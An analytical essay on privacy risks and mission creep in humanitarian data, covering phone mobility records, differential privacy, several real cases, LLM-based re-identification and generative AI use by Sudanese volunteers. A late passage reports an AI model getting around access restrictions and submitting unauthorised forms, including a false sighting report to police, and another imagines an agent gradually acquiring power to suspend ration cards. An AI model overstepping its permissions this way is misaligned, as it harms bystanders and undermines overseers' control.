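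The harm from revealing that someone is in a dataset depends on the group it covers. An outsider learns almost nothing from knowing that a man is a Vodacom customer. But Flowminder's June 2026 analysis followed only people who had recently been in affected health zones, and someone known to be in that group could lose a job or a seat on a bus. The risk from that analysis seems low. Flowminder followed hundreds of thousands of people and published three-week averages for whole health zones, and membership inference, the attack that would reveal who was included, often weakens rapidly once a total covers more than a few thousand people. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock tried this attack on their own tables of journeys, and it scored only 0.62 to 0.63 even before they added any protection.

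Very detailed totals can reveal even individual people's movements. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reduced phone records from a large Chinese city to the number of users at each tower in each time slot, then rebuilt individual paths from those counts with an accuracy of 73–91%. This is possible because people's movements are regular. The average user in the data spent 83% of the time at five towers. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva (2024) repeated the experiment on two public datasets and improved the accuracy by up to 16%.

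Rebuilt paths have no names attached, but they are similar to the records in the coded file, so the four-point results apply to them. These experiments used exact counts for thousands of towers over consecutive time slots. A single three-week average for each health zone has no sequence of slots, so no path can be rebuilt from it. The risk grows with the number and detail of the tables, so a daily release by tower would be much riskier, though also more useful in an epidemic.

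### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits these leaks by adding random noise to the totals. It is a mathematical guarantee. Take two versions of the data that are identical except that one contains an extra journey. A method is differentially private if it is almost equally likely to produce any given table from either version:

probability of the table with the journey ≤ e^ε × probability of the table without it

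Under differential privacy, adding or removing one journey from the data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. At a budget of 0.5, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. An outsider who starts out thinking it equally likely that the journey is or isn't in the data can then become at most 1.65 ÷ 2.65 = 62% sure either way.

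The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its width is the scale:

noise scale = the most that one contribution can change the totals ÷ ε

One journey changes one count by 1, so at a budget of 0.5 the scale of the noise is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The noise is smaller than 1.4 in either direction half the time, and smaller than 6 in 95% of cases. The operator might publish the count of 120 travellers as 122 and the count of 119 as 121, and nobody could tell whether the customer who objected had been among them.

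But people make more than one journey. If a person can appear in 20 counts, noise of scale 2 hides each journey separately but not the person, whose total budget is 20 × 0.5 = 10. At that level an outsider could in theory become more than 99.9% sure that the person is in the data. Hiding the whole person at a budget of 0.5 takes a scale of 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. The effect on a published count depends on its size:

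| True number of travellers | Published figure in 95% of cases, scale 2 | Published figure in 95% of cases, scale 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,994 to 5,006 | 4,880 to 5,120 |
| 30 | 24 to 36 | 0 to 150 |

The larger noise hardly matters to the flow of 5,000, but it is often as large as the flow of 30 itself. Nearly a quarter of the time, the table would show no travellers on the smaller route. It would be just as likely to show 30 or more travellers on a route that nobody used.

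Google's mobility data shows how easily protection of journeys can be mistaken for protection of people. Google added noise to weekly counts of journeys by 300 million users of its Maps app, and a study that used the data stated that an outsider could improve on a random guess by about 16% at best. The formula above gives that number for Google's budget of 0.66, but only for someone who makes a single journey. In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) found that one of them made 32 different journeys in a typical week, which would let an outsider be 95.4% certain that he was in the data. Their calculation assumes that the outsider knows everyone else's records, which they admit is probably unrealistic when trusted researchers share totals. Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), who carried out the original study,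 published a reply.

Guan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experiments. Their method failed only when the added noise was enough to hide all of a person's data, or at least a full day of it, and few organisations add that much.

Kohli and colleagues used phone records from Afghanistan and Rwanda to test how noise affects decisions in a crisis. They set the privacy budget at 0.5, scaled the noise to protect single journeys, and hid counts below 15. In a simulated epidemic, officials restricted an area once an estimated 20% of its people had the disease. The noisy data led to the same decision as the exact data 96–99% of the time with province-level tables, but only 72–91% of the time with district-level tables, where the counts are smaller.

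Adding enough noise to hide all of a person's journeys, rather than a single journey, made estimates less accurate in one of the two real crises studied. After the 2015 battle for the Afghan city of Kunduz, the estimated number of people leaving was off by 2–3% with noise that hid single journeys and by 15–18% with noise that hid all of a person's journeys. For the 2008 earthquake at Lake Kivu in Rwanda, the stronger protection gave slightly more accurate estimates. Neither kind of noise made much difference to which areas appeared to be the main destinations.

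The privacy budget also adds up over time. The average Afghan subscriber travelled between provinces 14 times in the 305 days covered by the tables, so at 0.5 per journey the total is 7. Kohli and colleagues describe this as at most a sevenfold increase in what an outsider learns, but by the definition above the factor is e^7, or about 1,100. That is an upper limit, and a real outsider would find it hard to get near it. Still, noise sized for single journeys guarantees little to someone whose data appears in a year of daily releases.

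Kohli and colleagues argue that hiding small flows may do little harm in an epidemic, since places with few travellers spread less disease. That is true on average but can fail at the start of an outbreak, which often begins in a small place with only small flows out of it. Suppose 30 people a week travel to a port from a mining village where 5% of people are infected, and 5,000 travel there from a city where one person in 10,000 is infected. On average, the village sends 1.5 infected travellers a week and the city 0.5. Noise of scale 40 would barely change the city's traveller count but would obscure the village's. Goma had an early case despite its low place in Flowminder's ranking.

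One option is to add up several weeks of counts before adding the noise, which makes the counts larger but delays the warning. Another is to let a few analysts work with exact counts inside the operator's systems, as in Congo, and add noise only to what they publish. The method Flowminder describes for its June analysis includes no added noise. That seems reasonable for one report on large zones, but it would be a poor choice for a daily series.

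### When a correct count endangers a community

Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a total and leaves the total almost intact. Sometimes the total is the danger.

Suppose 5,000 people, nearly all from one ethnic group, flee a valley that an armed group has attacked. A table of phone movements shows 3,800 of them in one district and 1,200 in another. An aid agency can use the table to decide where to send tents, but the armed group can use the same correct figures to decide where to search for them, without re-identifying anyone.

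More noise can't solve this problem. Hiding the movement of all 5,000 people at a privacy budget of 0.5 would take noise with a scale of 5,000 ÷ 0.5 = 10,000, which would hide the movement from the agency too. The table is equally accurate for every reader, so protection has to come from deciding who receives it, how soon and in how much detail.

The Kunduz example shows that the concern is realistic. The battle displaced more than 100,000 people, and Kohli and colleagues could still identify the main destinations from their noisy tables about nine times out of ten. They count this as a success, which it is for an aid agency, but they do not consider what the Taliban could have done with the same tables.

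In its June 2026 report, Flowminder published the 90 zones where people from Beni, Butembo and Katwa, three zones of war-torn Nord-Kivu, had spent the most time. Most of their movement is probably ordinary travel for trade and family, which local armed groups already know about. The report's annexes are more sensitive. They map where the same people were before and after early May and highlight the zones that gained or lost them. Flowminder included these maps because a sudden change indicates that something has pushed or pulled people, and flight from an attack would appear as such a change. Health zones are large, so the maps would not lead anyone to a particular camp or village, but maps by cell tower might.

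It is hard to know how often such information has led to violence, since an armed group is unlikely to explain how it found its victims. A group with lookouts on the roads may not need phone data at all. But where the risk is real, data protection law gives little help, because a table of this kind contains no personal data.

### What language models add

Aid agencies hold large amounts of text, such as interview notes, complaints and chatbot conversations, and may remove the names before sharing it. The main protection for this text was the work needed to identify the speakers. A determined investigator could often recognise a speaker from the details, but this took hours of reading and searching, so they would not do it for thousands of people.

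Language models have made this much easier. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). Many people could still fit a description such as a nurse from Bunia in her thirties, so Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify the individual writer. They mostly used accounts whose owners they already knew and removed the obvious clues first.

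| Test | People | Correctly identified | Share of the models' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the owners of accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Naming scientists from interview transcripts | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Finding a known person's Hacker News account among 89,000 | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Matching a person's posts in one Reddit film forum with their posts in others | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

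The older method of matching people by structured data reached only 0.1% in the third test. Searching the web for one person cost between one and four dollars.

The interview transcripts are the closest to aid work. The AI company Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues used a model to try to identify the scientists in the 33 interviews that discussed their past research. It named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, got two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

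Scientists are easy to identify because they publish papers about the work they describe. A farmer who fled Ituri probably has no such record online. The owners of the Hacker News accounts had linked to their career profiles, so they may have been less careful than people who want to hide. Lermen and colleagues mention a study in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. These are good reasons to expect lower re-identification rates for people in a crisis.

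But someone looking for a displaced person may not need the web, because a government or an armed group may have its own list, such as a population register or the names of everyone from a village. The third and fourth tests resemble this situation, since the models compared two collections of text without searching anywhere else. Success depended heavily on how much the person had said. In the film test, when nine in ten of their matches had to be correct, the models matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. An interview about fleeing a village may mention dozens of dates, places and relatives.

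Some of those details are times and places, the kind of outside knowledge the four-point result assumes. Lermen and colleagues did not test text against phone records, so it is unknown how well the two would work together. Their estimates for larger crowds are also rough. They tested up to 10,000 candidates in one experiment and extended the trend to a million, where they estimated the models would still identify about 35% of people at 90% precision. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give a more formal way to make such forecasts from small trials in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*.

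Models can also remove identifying details from text, though some clues survive. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block the use of their models for re-identification, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest testing whether a model can identify the people in a dataset before publishing it. At their upper price, testing 300 interviews would cost an aid agency about $1,200. Unless the agency ran a model on its own computers, it would also have to send the interviews to an AI company, which several agencies avoid.

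## Mission creep: when data and tools gain new uses

Mission creep is the spread of data or a tool to uses, users or periods beyond those that justified it. Consent covers one particular use, and a table that is harmless in a health ministry may be dangerous in the hands of an army, so people can lose protection if the use changes after they hand over their data. This can happen without a leak or a crime, and the people who cause it often have good reasons.

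### Four kinds of creep, and legitimate reuse

Suppose a phone operator gives a health ministry a weekly table of journeys so it can decide where to send its Ebola teams. The arrangement can then grow in four ways.

| Kind of creep | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | what the data are for | the ministry uses the table to plan bus routes |
| New user | who has the data | the ministry passes the table to the army |
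| Longer duration | how long the use lasts | the table still arrives every week two years after the last case |
| New power | what the user can do to people | the ministry closes roads on the strength of the table |

One decision can involve several of these changes. Police who obtain the table to look for smugglers are a new user with a new purpose and a new power. Distinguishing the changes still matters, because a rule against one kind may not stop another. Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, might prevent the data's use for bus routes. It would not prevent its use for roadblocks, because the ministry closes roads and sends out teams for the same purpose, to control Ebola.

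Not every reuse of data is mission creep. All mobility estimates reuse operators' billing records, so a ban on new uses would rule out the estimates too. A reuse is legitimate if the organisation could have justified collecting the data for that purpose and announces the new use before it begins. As with the original use, the justification may be consent or a public interest. An epidemiologist who studies last year's journeys to prepare for next year's cholera would usually meet these conditions. A general who wants the same data to find the families of deserters would not, because no operator could have justified collecting it for that purpose. Announcing the new use matters because people who don't know about it can't object or leave their phones at home.

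### New purpose: TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, used Bluetooth to record which other users came close. It stored the record encrypted on the user's phone and deleted it after 25 days. The health ministry received the record only if the user tested positive. In June 2020, when 1.5 million people had voluntarily downloaded the app, the minister in charge assured Parliament that the data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). The government later handed out a wearable token that did the same job.

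On 4 January 2021 Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, said in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The next day Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets the police order anyone to produce data, including a phone or token with TraceTogether records on it. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he added. Malay Mail (2021) reported that 78% of residents were taking part by then and that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. Keeping the records on people's own phones had protected the data against routine collection by the state, but not against an order to hand over the phone.

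The police had held this legal power all along, so Balakrishnan's assurance was wrong when he gave it. Police use of the data counts as mission creep only when compared with what the government had told people. That is the right comparison because people had relied on the assurance when deciding whether to carry the app.

In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, acknowledged "our error" and promised a law, which Parliament passed in February. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists seven categories of serious offence for which the police could use the data, including killings, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Researchers could still use anonymised data, and agencies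 had to delete the personal data once the pandemic was over.

The law made the new purpose official and also narrowed it, since the police could previously have demanded the data for any offence. People who joined later had at least been told about the police use in advance, which met that part of the test. Those who had already joined, relying on the earlier promise, had no such notice.

MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that the government had deleted all the contact-tracing data by 1 February 2024, except those for a murder case from May 2020. The police will keep these indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. This is presumably the case Balakrishnan mentioned in 2021. The murder took place before the June 2020 assurance, although MDDI does not say when the police obtained the data.

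### New user: the Rohingya registration lists

More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mainly Muslim people from Myanmar, have fled or been driven into Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government registered them together, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food and other services. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) documents that between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. From 2019 the lists drew on the joint registration.

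Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said that UNHCR staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The one whom staff asked felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another saw on his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps for fear that Bangladesh would send them back, though Bangladesh had not forced anyone to return by then.

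UNHCR rejects this account. It says staff asked every family separately and explicitly about Myanmar, confirmed the answer at least twice, and gave the same aid to those who refused. If so, the transfer was not mission creep, because the refugees knew about the second use and accepted it.

UNHCR's own statements make the refugees' account more convincing. In September 2018 a UNHCR officer said on Rohingya radio that the card had nothing to do with repatriation, though the officer also mentioned that Bangladesh would give Myanmar some limited information. UNHCR later conceded to Human Rights Watch that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases, and that it had not done the full data protection impact assessment that its own policy requires. But 24 people are a tiny sample, and Human Rights Watch seems to have looked for people on the lists, who had the most reason to be angry.

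The lists held 830,000 names, about 94% of the roughly 880,000 refugees UNHCR counted. This isn't a consent rate, because the lists from 2018 did not come from the joint registration. But either very few people refused, or refusing did not keep a name off the lists. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them freely agreed, because refugees had protested against the registration in November 2018, partly out of fear that it would lead to forced returns.

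The two governments had planned the transfer from the start. Their repatriation agreement of November 2017 required Bangladesh to vet refugees for Myanmar, and a further agreement allowed both governments to use data from UN agencies. Rahman, an outside observer, recalls in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* warning in 2017 that biometric data could help force people to return.

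Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, so a military junta now holds the lists, and neither Bangladesh nor UNHCR had any say in the change. The junta still uses them. DW reports that in April 2025 Myanmar confirmed 180,000 people from the lists as eligible to return, up from 42,000 four years earlier.

### Longer duration: Canada's mobility data

The Public Health Agency of Canada began using data on people's movements in March 2020 to see how Covid-19 might spread and whether people were staying at home. Most Canadians learned of this only in December 2021, according to Citizen Lab's *Mobility Data and Canadian Privacy Law Explained* (2022). Complainants put the number of devices at 33 million, while the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) gives the agency's own figure of just under 14 million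 people. About nine million were customers of the operator Telus. The others used phone apps that shared their location, and the agency received this data through the analytics company BlueDot.

The programme came to light when the agency tried to extend it. *Collection and Use of Mobility Data by the Government of Canada* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, describes the tender of 17 December 2021, which covered Covid-19 and "other public health applications" and ran to May 2023 with three optional extra years. An arrangement that began as an emergency measure in March 2020 could thus have lasted until May 2026. An agency official told the committee that the aim was to explore uses for the data after the pandemic, without committing the agency to anything. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, replied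 in effect that without specific limits, people would always find other uses for the data.

The committee asked the government to suspend the tender, and the House of Commons backed the request in February 2022 with the votes of the opposition parties. The government did not suspend the tender, which expired ten days after the vote. The BlueDot contract expired a month later.

In 2023 the Privacy Commissioner rejected all 12 complaints. Canada's Privacy Act covers only information about identifiable people, and the Commissioner saw no serious possibility that the agency could identify anyone. Seven government employees could view coded records of individual phones on Telus's system, but they could take away only totals covering at least 20 devices. The reasoning is weaker for BlueDot. The Commissioner accepted the minimum group size as higher than the threshold of 11 in an earlier court case,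 but BlueDot's minimum was five devices until January 2022.

Because the totals were not personal information, the act set no limit on how long the agency could receive them or what it could do with them. Any such limit had to come from Parliament or the contracts.

This is the mildest of the four cases. The user stayed the same, the purpose changed little, and the agency got only totals. The agency could probably have publicly defended the longer programme, for instance as a way to track influenza. But it failed the other half of the test, because the government had relied on a web page and a news release that did not mention mobility data, which the Commissioner found insufficient.

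### New power: South Korea's quarantines in 2015

McDonald, the critic of the Ebola proposals, describes South Korea's quarantines during the 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) as phone-based. MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. Whether this description is accurate depends on whether McDonald means how the authorities chose people for quarantine or how they made sure those people stayed at home.

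Lee and Ki (2015), in *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea*, write that investigators mostly identified contacts without phone data, using hospital lists and security cameras. Investigators at first defined a close contact as someone who had touched a patient or spent more than an hour within two metres of one. They dropped the one-hour rule after a doctor caught the disease in under five minutes. They began using phone mast data after a probable patient travelled to the island of Jeju while ill and gave an account that conflicted with that of companions.

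*Epidemiological investigation of the 119th confirmed Middle East Respiratory Syndrome coronavirus case* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2015) describes the case of a man who worked at a police station. The investigators used his phone location, card payments and camera footage to look for the source of his infection but did not find it. They quarantined or monitored his family, ten colleagues, hospital staff and patients, and the passengers on a train he had taken.

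Phones did play a part in enforcing quarantine. Medical Xpress' *S. Korea vows 'all-out' effort to curb growing MERS outbreak* (2015) reported on 7 June that the government would track the phones of people in quarantine. Three days later, a health ministry official said in KIOS's *Creepy Or Comforting?* (2015), an American radio report, that phone companies supplied a person's exact location at a given time. Health workers also phoned and visited people. McDonald is therefore right about how the state supervised quarantine, though largely wrong about how it chose whom to quarantine.

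The enforcement alone makes this a case of new power. A phone company needs to know where a phone is to connect calls, and the state used that information to check whether a named person was obeying an order to stay at home. The official said the vast majority had consented but that the law did not require consent, so the consent is worth little. Lee and Ki, one of whom worked for the disease control agency, describe the law as less clear. They write that investigators had many difficulties because no rules reconciled their work with the Personal Information Protection Act.

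*COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* reports that the South Korean government responded after MERS by amending the infectious disease act so that agencies could access individuals' location histories. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* reports that during Covid-19 the government also gave provincial and local authorities access to location data, and added a duty to delete data afterwards. A method that investigators had improvised for one traveller became a standing power, although the state at least did so openly, through legislation.

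### Why data and tools spread

The simplest cause of mission creep is that the data already exist. No government would give every resident a proximity sensor to solve one murder, but once most residents have one, the police need only ask for a phone. The person who decides on the new use compares its benefit with the small extra effort of asking. The much larger downside, that people may trust the next app less, falls on someone else.

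Data holders find it hard to refuse requests from authorities with legal power over them. Balakrishnan pointed out that Singapore's police could also demand phone and bank records, even those protected by privacy laws. In *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)* (2021), Singh, an opposition MP, asked when the police would use their power, and the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, answered that the power came with a duty. If the police ignored TraceTogether data in a murder case, Shanmugam said, someone might even take them to court. On that view, the police have to justify not using the data. UNHCR was in a weaker position than any phone company, since it works in Bangladesh with the government's permission.

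Emergencies also tend to end without anyone announcing it. Canada's agency was still describing its tender as a pandemic response 21 months after the pandemic began. Singapore's law required a minister to name an end date, but that took almost three years.

Funders probably contribute to mission creep by rewarding reuse. A donor who has paid for a registration system will ask what else it can do, and an agency that reports three uses for one dataset looks efficient. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other causes, because agencies rarely publish their conversations with donors.

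### Creep without new data

An analyst who wants a new kind of estimate from phone records usually has to ask the operator, which can refuse. A frontier AI system removes this step because it can already do thousands of tasks. Suppose an agency adopts a chatbot to translate complaints from refugees. A tired caseworker could also ask it which complainants seem to be lying. The data and the contract would be the same, but the agency would now be using the chatbot to judge people's honesty without having tested it for that, and its managers might never find out.

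Suppliers can also change a tool after an agency has bought it. For *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Coppi (2026) interviewed 70 people in aid, government, business and research. Coppi concludes that AI mostly enters agencies through updates and add-ons to software they already use, without a formal decision to adopt it. Some users don't know it is there. Access Now campaigns on these issues, and Coppi's definition of an algorithmic system covers much more than frontier AI. Still, the finding is consistent with the gap between use and policy in Parkinson's survey of aid workers. An update can also invalidate earlier tests. If a supplier replaced the model behind the International Rescue Committee's Signpost assistant, the committee's test results would be for the old version.

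AI agents can gain power in small steps. For example, an aid agency might use an agent to answer staff questions about a food distribution list. The agent works well, so the agency lets it flag families who seem to have registered twice, and later message them. In a busy month, someone allows it to suspend their ration cards until they reply. Every step saves work, and none looks like a new project that needs approval. By the end, the agent can stop families from getting food instead of only providing information about them, though the agency has collected no new data.

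A chatbot also creates a dataset. If displaced people ask it which border crossings are open, its logs show who is thinking of leaving and from where. The agency can legitimately read some conversations to find wrong answers if it tells users, because it could have asked for that from the start. It might also be justified in giving a ministry weekly totals to prepare for arrivals. But the host country's police may be able to demand the full logs, as Singapore's police could demand a phone, and few people would have asked about the crossings if they had expected the police to see their questions.

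### The cost of refusing reuse

Shanmugam asked Parliament to imagine how a murder victim's family would feel if the police did not use the data. Public health officials can make the same argument with higher stakes, since data gathered for one outbreak might save lives in the next. The argument has some merit. *COVID-19 Case Tracking System in Quarantine Policy* credits infection tracking, which rests on the powers adopted after MERS, with helping South Korea control Covid-19. Flowminder could analyse Congo's 2026 Ebola epidemic quickly, probably in part because it was already working with Vodacom.

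In both countries, however, responders mainly reused the means of getting and analysing data. South Korea reused a legal procedure, and Flowminder reused a partnership and its methods. Ordinary travel patterns from before the outbreak were also useful. None of this required keeping old records of named people. A list of who stood near whom in May 2020 would not help against a virus in 2026. Deletion can still slow a later response. When Singapore closed TraceTogether, it also erased the registration details it had kept for a quick restart, so a new system would have to sign everyone up again. MDDI accepted this because it considered a severe outbreak unlikely in the near future.

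The Rohingya lists are a harder case because the old personal records do have value. Most Rohingya have no papers to show that they come from Myanmar, and UNHCR wanted to record their former homes to protect their right to return. But the records can be kept from Myanmar until a refugee who wants to go back asks for them as proof. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting repatriation data separately, ideally with a strict firewall between the databases. That would keep nearly all of the records' benefit.

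Reuse can also lead to deaths if it drives people away. TraceTogether recorded a meeting only if both people carried the app or token. If a random 80% of people took part, it would capture 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of meetings. If police access then persuaded one participant in eight to stop, participation would fall to 70% and the share of meetings captured to 49%, a loss of almost a quarter. There is no sign of such a fall in Singapore, where participation rose from 78% in early January 2021 to more than 80% by 1 February. However, these figures count everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, including any who didn't carry it.

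Asking for a new justification each time can take too long. Singapore's government took four weeks after Tan's answer to bring its bill to Parliament, even under an urgent procedure. TraceTogether records lasted 25 days, so police who waited for the law would have lost the evidence. The government could have avoided this by deciding before it launched the app whether police could use the records in murder cases, and telling people then. A health ministry and a phone operator can likewise agree in advance which later outbreaks their arrangement will cover, and tell subscribers.

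## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI systems

The disputes over phone records can guide aid agencies on frontier AI only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. The case that they are is an argument by analogy:

1. Phone records and frontier AI systems are both powerful tools with many uses.
2. Outsiders offer them to a country or a community.
3. The offer comes during a crisis, when the usual checks are weak.
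4. Nobody has shown that the tools help.
5. The people concerned cannot refuse.
6. Aid agencies should therefore be as cautious with frontier AI as the critics wanted them to be with phone records.

McDonald complained in 2016 that a disaster gives outsiders an implied licence to experiment. The complaint seems to fit both phone data and frontier AI, but some of the premises fit AI better than others do.

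### Testing the premises

AI has even more uses than phone records. Every new estimate from the records needed specialists and the phone operator's agreement, whereas a chatbot can translate a leaflet and suggest a drug dose within the same minute.

In 2014, researchers in Boston and Stockholm were outsiders offering help when they asked West African operators for phone records. That description fits AI less well. American companies built the best-known systems, but people often start using them without an outsider bringing them. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms about generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Of the 49 who used it in their relief work, 43 did so on their own phones.

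People use both phone data and frontier AI in crises, but a crisis hampers the use of AI more. Phone operators collect records whether or not anyone plans to analyse them, while a volunteer needs a charged phone and a signal to use a chatbot.

The benefit of AI in aid work is unproven. The evidence consists mostly of accuracy tests and reports by staff, much as it did for phone records in 2014. No published study of a frontier system in aid work matches the Togo evaluation, which estimated how many more poor people the phone method reached than the alternative would have.

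A phone subscriber can stay out of the records only by giving up the phone. A volunteer can easily decline to use a chatbot, and 30 of the 89 people in the Sudanese survey did not use one for their relief work. But the families on a volunteer's delivery list, like phone subscribers, have little chance to refuse, because they may never learn that someone has pasted their names into a chatbot.

### Differences that change the lessons

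The analogy also leaves out several differences.

| | Phone records | Frontier AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What comes out | a figure for an analyst to interpret | advice to whoever asks, or an action |
| A typical error | a wrong number, the same for every reader | a well-written wrong answer, which may differ for each person |
| Who has to agree first | the operator, and often the regulator | nobody but the user |
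| What happens without it | officials use a map or a simple travel model | a person may get no help at all |

In 2014 the operators and regulators could stop the use of phone records by not releasing them. Nobody can stop the use of AI this way, because a volunteer can start using it without anyone releasing a dataset. An agency that bans chatbots cannot see what its staff do on their own phones, and a volunteer network may have no one who could issue a ban. Many of the critics' remedies were rules for whoever holds the data, and such rules would miss most of the AI use in Sudan. Personal data still leave the agency in small amounts when people paste lists and interview notes into chatbots, and language models can sometimes identify the people in such text even without names.

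Errors are also harder to find in a chatbot's answers than in a table of journeys made from phone data. Every reader gets the same table, so one careful analyst can find a mistake for all of them. Usually only the person who asked sees a chatbot's wrong answer, and its wording may not show that it is wrong.

The requirement that a tool improve on what people would have without it carries over to frontier AI, but it can lead to a different conclusion. In Haiti a gravity model predicted the spread of cholera nearly as well as phone records did, so going without the records would have made little difference. A displaced man who needs insulin at night may have nobody to ask but a chatbot, which could leave him better off even if it is sometimes wrong.

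AI agents can do harm without persuading anyone. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists cases in which its model Claude got around access restrictions or submitted forms it should not have on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one instance the model told a police department it had seen someone matching the description in a homicide case.

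### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

The best evidence on how people use AI during a crisis comes from the study by Ali and colleagues. War broke out in Sudan in April 2023. In 2026, 33.7 million people there need urgent help, and 37% of health facilities do not function. The Emergency Response Rooms are a network of more than 700 volunteer groups with over 26,000 members, named after the WhatsApp chats in which they first organised. They run kitchens, support hospitals and distribute supplies.

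Two members of the research team belong to the network. One of them sent a survey in Arabic to contacts, who passed it on, and 89 people answered. In August and September 2026 the team then interviewed 15 volunteers for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine used generative AI in their relief work and six did not. In the survey, 49 people (55.1%) used it, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. All 89 also responded to a list of statements, including these:

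| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI is useful in fast-paced relief work | 65.2% | 25.8% |
| Its information is usually accurate | 41.6% | 34.8% |
| It understands local words, places and context in Sudan | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| It could expose sensitive information about the people we help | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| I usually need to verify its output | 70.8% | 16.9% |
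| In urgent situations I cannot rely on it without human review | 62.9% | 21.3% |
| My internet connection is stable enough to use it | 44.9% | 38.2% |

More people found AI useful than found it accurate. That makes sense for the most common tasks, which were translation (22 of the 49 users), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). A volunteer who knows both languages can correct a translation, and one who was at the food distribution can correct a post about it.

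The figures describe only these 89 people, not the whole network. Taking part mostly required a phone, a connection and some safety, so the true share of users is probably lower.

The central finding is that war makes generative AI most useful where its output is hardest to verify. When fighting cuts volunteers off from doctors, engineers and colleagues, they turn to a chatbot, but they also lose contact with anyone who could tell them whether its answers are right.

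A volunteer who organises kitchens and supplies in Khartoum imagined a girl having a seizure while sheltering from the fighting. There is no doctor nearby, and taking her to one would put her life at risk, so the quickest thing is to ask a chatbot. First aid for a seizure is simple and well documented, and a good model would probably get it right. It is much harder to judge whether the girl needs a hospital badly enough to justify the journey, because that depends partly on the fighting along the road.

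In the other example, which really happened, a volunteer inspecting the solar power system of a dialysis centre worried that shadows would fall on the panels. He was alone, had no measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return. He gave Google's Gemini photographs and the position of the sun, and it assessed the risk. He then took the assessment to the engineer in charge of the installation, who had already allowed for the shadows.

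Neither example shows that AI works well when nobody can check its answers. The seizure was hypothetical, and at the dialysis centre an expert checked the answer and learned nothing new. The interview evidence for the central finding is also thin. Of the 217 interview passages the team sorted by theme, only three concern turning to AI because danger had put other help out of reach, although the number of passages is a poor guide to how often this happens. All but one of the interviewees declined to share their screens for security reasons, so the team rarely saw the tools in use. The finding is best read as a well-grounded account of why volunteers value AI in such moments.

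The interviews are stronger evidence on the risks. A volunteer who had worked on the front lines said that "having a phone was itself a crime". Armed men searched phones and could take a message or a search history as a sign of support for the other side. Neither a better model nor a stricter privacy policy would remove this danger, which exists before anyone types a question.

Volunteers who used AI set their own limits on what to share. One working on women's programmes would store lists of aid recipients in an online drive but would not give them to a chatbot. Another asked a chatbot for only the outline of a project report and added names and budgets by hand. But three others who stated similar limits also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. It is unclear whether they removed identifying details first.

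Using AI can also damage a group's standing with the donors who pay for its food and medicine. One team wrote a project proposal and used AI only to arrange it and make tables, but the donors told the team they thought AI had written the whole project.

### The verification problem

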